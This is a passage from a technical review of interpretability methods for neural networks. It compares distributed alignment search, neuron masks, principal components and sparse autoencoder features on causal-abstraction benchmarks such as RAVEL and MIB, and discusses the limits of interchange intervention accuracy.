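A rotation must read and write along the same direction. With the direction (1, 1)/√2, the same swap gives (0, 0), which moves number only halfway. Rotations therefore limit this problem but don't remove it, since later layers can amplify a partial change, as in the three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues built. The example may also help explain why relaxing the right-angle requirement let two different counting programs fit the same GRU.

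*Parasite Features* adds that finding a parasite does not prove that the real variable is absent, because the network might represent it nonlinearly.

### Stronger criteria than IIA

Recent formal work helps explain why IIA leaves so much undecided. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that a model consisting only of a network's inputs and outputs already counts as a causal abstraction of the network. An abstraction can therefore be valid without describing anything that happens in between. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* notes that even exact agreement under intervention does not establish where the network represents each variable. For that, the definition must also assign each variable its own block of the network. Even then, several assignments can pass, as Méloux and colleagues' alignments to sets of units show.

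*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that alignments are not unique and restricts which maps count. The maps between a network's layers and their simplified representations must be linear and must never lengthen a vector. This should make it harder for a map to amplify a weak trace of a variable until it looks like a strong signal.

Lorenz and Tull proved which assignments of variables to the network meet their stricter, mechanism-by-mechanism standard, but did not establish how often typical alignments would meet it.

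Muratore and Mathis (2026) observed in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA uses the algorithm only to predict an answer for each swap, and concluded that researchers need not write a complete algorithm. For a multiple-choice question, their method needs only the answer labels and a rule that the base should take the position of the source's answer. The method then searches for a subspace that makes the frozen model follow this rule. Muratore and Mathis used only linear maps because success with nonlinear ones would be less informative.

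Their observation also clarifies what an ordinary DAS result supports. If a swap transfers the position of an answer, that is evidence that the subspace carries the position. Evidence for the algorithm's account of how the model found the position has to come from other interventions that test those earlier steps.

Other researchers have kept IIA but changed how they use it. Li and colleagues use the pattern of failed swaps to find distinctions the algorithm lacks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes evaluating causal claims with guarantees that remain valid whenever a researcher stops testing. The guarantees address errors from testing too few swaps, but a larger sample cannot separate two algorithms that predict the same outputs.

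In their study of language models that track several contexts, Steele and colleagues replied directly to the theorem. They argued that their map was linear, that it beat random subspaces, and that one would not expect an accidental fit to transfer to new types of context or to separate a model's report from its reasoning. This reply is reasonable because the theorem does not apply to their map, and the training objective had not directly rewarded either the transfer or the separation.

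### Consequences for single units

Aligning a variable with one unit is the most restrictive of these tests. In a layer of 1,000 units, the variable can be aligned with only 1,000 candidates. A single direction has 999 adjustable numbers, and an unrestricted map has no limit on how many it can have. If a one-unit alignment predicts the results of swaps on new inputs, the search had very little freedom to create the match. The same score is somewhat less surprising for a learned direction and not at all surprising for an unrestricted map.

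A failure to find an alignment is least informative when the search is limited to single units. The AND network fails the one-unit test even though its hidden layer encodes *p* exactly, and the small GRUs would fail with every rotation even though they store the whole sequence. Under the theorem's assumptions, an alignment always exists when the maps are unrestricted, so a failure in that case means the search missed it.

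The advantage of using whole units shrinks as researchers allow more combinations. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of perfect alignments using only whole units, because they could choose any set of units, any suitable rule for translating the activations, and any of two or more algorithms. Even when a variable aligns with a single unit on the tested inputs, that unit may respond to something unrelated on others.

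Still, the results from networks with a known algorithm support starting with the simplest map. Their variables occupied designated units, and tests on units identified the right algorithm as clearly as rotations did. Only the flexible map made the wrong algorithm look as good as the right one. *Parasite Features* recommends using more expressive maps when simple ones fail, together with tasks difficult enough to expose a false match.

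## Benchmarks that compare neurons, learned features and aligned subspaces

Most of the experiments so far tested either units or learned subspaces, but not both under the same conditions. Two benchmarks compare them directly. In each, researchers name a variable, and every method has to find the part of an activation vector that carries it. The candidates are single units, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), features from a sparse autoencoder, and DAS subspaces. Atticus Geiger, who co-developed DAS, helped create both benchmarks, and their data and code are public.

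### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, without labels, to rewrite an activation vector *x* as a few active features. It calculates

f = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The list *f* has one number per feature, and there are usually several times as many features as units. Training penalizes the difference between x̂ and *x*. It also penalizes large feature values, which keeps most features at zero. Each feature has a direction in activation space that can involve every unit, as a DAS direction can. To swap a feature, researchers encode the base and the source, copy the feature's value from the source to the base, and decode the result.

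In principle, this avoids a problem that superposition causes for rotations. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, copying feature 1, which was absent, also weakened feature 2. An ideal SAE would encode that base as (0, 1, 0) and the source as (0, 0, 0). Feature 1 is 0 in both, so copying it changes nothing.

In practice, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lose information. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares methods that describe each activation vector with 64 numbers, excluding the direction of greatest variance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a standard SAE left 25% of the remaining variance unexplained, while a fixed set of 64 principal components left 69%.

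### Changing one attribute of an entity

A language model that represents Paris presumably represents the city's country, continent and language together. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether researchers can change one such attribute without changing the others. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each type.

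Suppose the base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is a sentence about Tokyo. Copying the continent should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap on "People in Paris speak" should still give "French". The researchers defined two scores:

- Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the source's value.
- Iso is the share of questions about other attributes for which the answer stays the same.

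The final score is the average of the Cause and Iso scores. A swap that does nothing has a Cause score near 0% and an Iso score near 100%, so its final score is close to 50%.

Ordinary DAS trains only on swaps that should change the answer. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version, which also trains on swaps that should leave the answer alone:

Loss = L_Cause + (average of L_Iso over the other attributes).

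Both terms are cross-entropy losses. The correct answer is the source's value in the first term and the base's own value in the second. The researchers did the same for neuron masks, using differential binary masking to learn which whole units to copy.

They ran the tests on the residual stream of Llama 2 7B, now an old model, at the last token of the entity's name. The table gives the average score in percent for entities and prompts not used in training.

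| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace from a probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Neuron mask, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The results for new cities help explain why DAS did better than the masks. With multi-task training, the two methods changed the target attribute about equally often (Cause was 57.1% for DAS and 59.9% for the mask). But the mask, which copies whole units, disturbed the other attributes much more (Iso was 89.8% for DAS and 63.8% for the mask), as one would expect if several attributes share the same units.

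For Nobel laureates, an ordinary neuron mask beat ordinary DAS by 57.8% to 55.5% on new entities and by 56.0% to 46.5% on new prompts, though multi-task DAS beat both methods. Part of the mask's score came from changing very little. For the year of the award, its Cause score on new entities was 0.7% and its Iso score was 91.8%.

Some attributes were hard to separate with any of the five methods that learned from labels. Changing a city's country tended to change its language too, and latitude and longitude were similarly entangled. Such different methods gave the same result, which suggests that the entanglement is in the model.

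The SAE features scored no better than a swap that does nothing. Their Cause was 23.7% for new cities and 5.0% for the language attribute. These scores may reflect how Huang and colleagues chose the features as much as the SAE itself. They trained a linear classifier to predict each attribute from the features, then kept the features with large weights. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found that such classifiers are poor at predicting the effects of interventions. When they switched off single features that affected the output, the classifier correctly predicted the direction of the change in 17–35% of cases, while an estimate from the model's gradients was right in 91–97%.

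The RAVEL researchers also trained the SAE themselves, on 100,000 sentences for each type of entity. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured a score of 70.6% for a public SAE of Gemma 2 2B on another version of RAVEL. This suggests that 48.6% is not the highest score an SAE can reach, but it does not show that SAEs beat DAS, because the model and procedure differ.

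### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A fairer test would choose neurons, principal components and SAE features in the same way. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, did this by learning a mask over each of the three from the effects of swaps. Their benchmark has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables. The second track includes:

- the position and the letter of the correct option, in simple questions about colors and in grade-school science questions
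- the carried digit in two-digit addition
- the continent, country and language of a city, from RAVEL
- the position and identity of the repeated name in sentences about two people.

The multiple-choice questions can distinguish the answer's position from its letter. Suppose the base has options labeled A to D, and the source has options labeled W to Z, with the second one correct. Copying the position should make the model answer "B", while copying the letter should make it answer "X".

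The researchers tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, and used GPT-2 Small for the sentences about names. They kept only examples that the model answered correctly. The table gives the IIA for Llama in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The last column comes from Muratore and Mathis, who later tested random subspaces of the same size as the DAS subspaces.

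| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, color questions | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) | 16 (31) |
| Position, color questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) | 33 (33) |
| Letter, science questions | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) | 17 (28) |
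| Position, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) | 33 (33) |
| Carried digit | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) | 26 (26) |
| Continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) | 62 (62) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) | 51 (51) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) | 56 (57) |

Results for Gemma were similar. Across both models and all eight variables, the layer averages were 71.5% for DAS, 64.4% for neurons, 57.5% for SAE features and 57.3% for principal components. Mueller and colleagues concluded that SAE features are no better than neurons, but this understates the difference, because SAE features had a lower layer average in all 16 comparisons.

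The gap between DAS and neurons narrows to about four points when each method uses its best layer. In a few of these comparisons neurons score higher than DAS, mostly for the letter of the answer. But copying the whole vector also works almost perfectly for the letter at some layers, so the higher scores don't show that only a few units encode the letter.

The RAVEL scores are inflated because a swap that does nothing passes the half of the test pairs in which the tested attribute should not change. It also passes whenever the two cities share the target attribute. If 24% of the remaining pairs shared a continent, doing nothing would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 62%, which is what the random subspace scored. Averaged over the six combinations of attribute and model, SAE features and random subspaces both scored 55.8%, neurons 58.7%, and DAS 65.0%. Even DAS achieved only about a fifth of the possible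 improvement over a random subspace.

No method convincingly located a variable for the carried digit. For Gemma, the best layer average was 33%, using neurons, compared with 26% for a random subspace. Mueller and colleagues suggested that the models might have no such variable or might represent it nonlinearly.

For the sentences about names, the researchers measured the squared error in a predicted difference between two scores, so lower is better. DAS, neurons and principal components had similar errors for the position of the repeated name, at 2.20, 2.22 and 2.24. For the name's identity, DAS had an error of 2.08, compared with 2.35 for neurons. However, Muratore and Mathis got 2.93 when they reran DAS, so its advantage over neurons is uncertain.

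### Later results on the same tasks

More flexible methods than DAS have since scored higher. In a public competition based on the benchmark, one team added nonlinear functions to DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised Llama's average score across layers from 75% to 83% for continent and from 58% to 70% for country. A simpler nonlinear version did equally well on these attributes but did not improve the result for the carried digit.

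These gains match or exceed DAS's lead over neurons on the same attributes. The organizers cited the theorem about unrestricted maps and asked for more controls, since a flexible map might learn the variable itself. The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, when comparing rotations with neurons.

Results from a newer approach suggest that unsupervised methods need not perform as poorly as SAEs. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided activation space into as many as 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions. They described an activation vector by the regions it falls in and its position within them. On tasks from the benchmark, this method beat SAEs, outperformed neuron masks on five of eight tasks, and often came close to DAS. A concept that is curved overall may be nearly flat within a small region, which could give local directions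 an advantage over a single set of global ones.

### Whether the comparison is fair

DAS trains on the same kind of swaps used in the test, and the researcher specifies which variable to look for. Mueller and colleagues were not surprised that it ranked first, and they proposed using its scores as a reference point for unsupervised methods.

A neuron mask learns from the same swaps and labels as DAS, so training on labelled swaps does not explain why DAS beats neurons. The remaining difference is that DAS is more flexible: for a vector of 4,096 numbers, a mask has 4,096 yes-or-no settings, while a 16-dimensional DAS subspace has about 65,000 adjustable numbers. Tests on new examples guard against simple memorization but not against the subspace illusion.

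Comparing SAE features with neurons is fairer than comparing them with DAS. An SAE's features are fixed before anyone specifies a variable, so supervision can only help choose among them. Neurons also exist in advance and go through the same selection. The SAE's failure to beat neurons is therefore more informative than its failure to beat DAS.

The usual DAS objective can also reward effects larger than those the network produces. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared copying only a learned direction with copying the whole vector. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, changing a single direction just before the output moved the model's verdict on a film review three times as far as replacing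 the entire input did. The other directions must have contributed about −2 times the effect of replacing the input.

When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the normal effect instead of maximizing the probability of the new answer, most of the excess disappeared. They argue that a larger effect alone is not evidence of a better alignment. This is a serious problem for CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of linguistic tasks, because it measures the size of effects. Its median DAS score was two to three times that of copying the whole vector. The problem affects IIA less because IIA counts only whether the answer is the predicted one. And on tasks such as RAVEL, copying the whole vector should fail because it also copies every other attribute.

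DAS trains subspaces on the correct answers, whereas Muratore and Mathis trained them on the model's own answers. At one site in Gemma, their subspaces scored 90.2%, against 91.7% for DAS with the same training budget. On RAVEL, however, their method scored lower than DAS for every attribute.

They also trained subspaces on science questions that Gemma sometimes got wrong. When Gemma had answered the source question incorrectly, a subspace trained on its own answers reproduced that answer in 85.9% of swaps, compared with 72.1% for one trained on the correct answers. The subspace trained on correct answers still scored slightly higher on the benchmark, 71.5% to 70.0%. A benchmark that counts correct answers can therefore favor a subspace that is worse at reproducing the model's actual answers.

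None of these scores measures how useful a method is for discovery. DAS can test for a continent variable only after someone proposes one, whereas a researcher can notice something unexpected while looking through neurons or SAE features. For example, in the study that sorted inputs by whether an alignment held, Li and colleagues used SAE features to predict where a hypothesis would fail. An SAE that does badly on RAVEL could still be useful in this way, but only if researchers can interpret its features. Shafran and colleagues found that on average 75% of active SAE features were not directly interpretable from the context.

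### Sets of neurons

The "neurons" column in these results measures masks that can select hundreds of units at once, not single-unit explanations. In RAVEL, the researchers tried features covering about 1% to 50% of the available dimensions. A claim that 400 units together carry the continent does not assign a meaning to any one of them. A single-unit explanation would need a mask of one unit, or a separate, tested role for each unit in a larger mask.

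A successful mask supports the weaker claim that researchers can change the variable by replacing whole units. This claim is close to the localist assumption that DAS was designed to avoid, but it is still compatible with a distributed code because the masks for two variables may share units. Comparing the masks for continent and country would show how many units they share. The low Iso scores for masks on RAVEL suggest that many of the selected units also affect other attributes.

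Mueller and colleagues took the strong results for masks as evidence that single dimensions can be useful for analysis, and the higher scores for DAS as evidence that other directions are generally better. Both conclusions rest mostly on results from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis by design. The small circuits found in the neuron basis, however, came from the hidden units inside feed-forward blocks. Comparing masks and DAS on those hidden units, with equal numbers of dimensions, would be a more demanding test of whether a rotation is needed.
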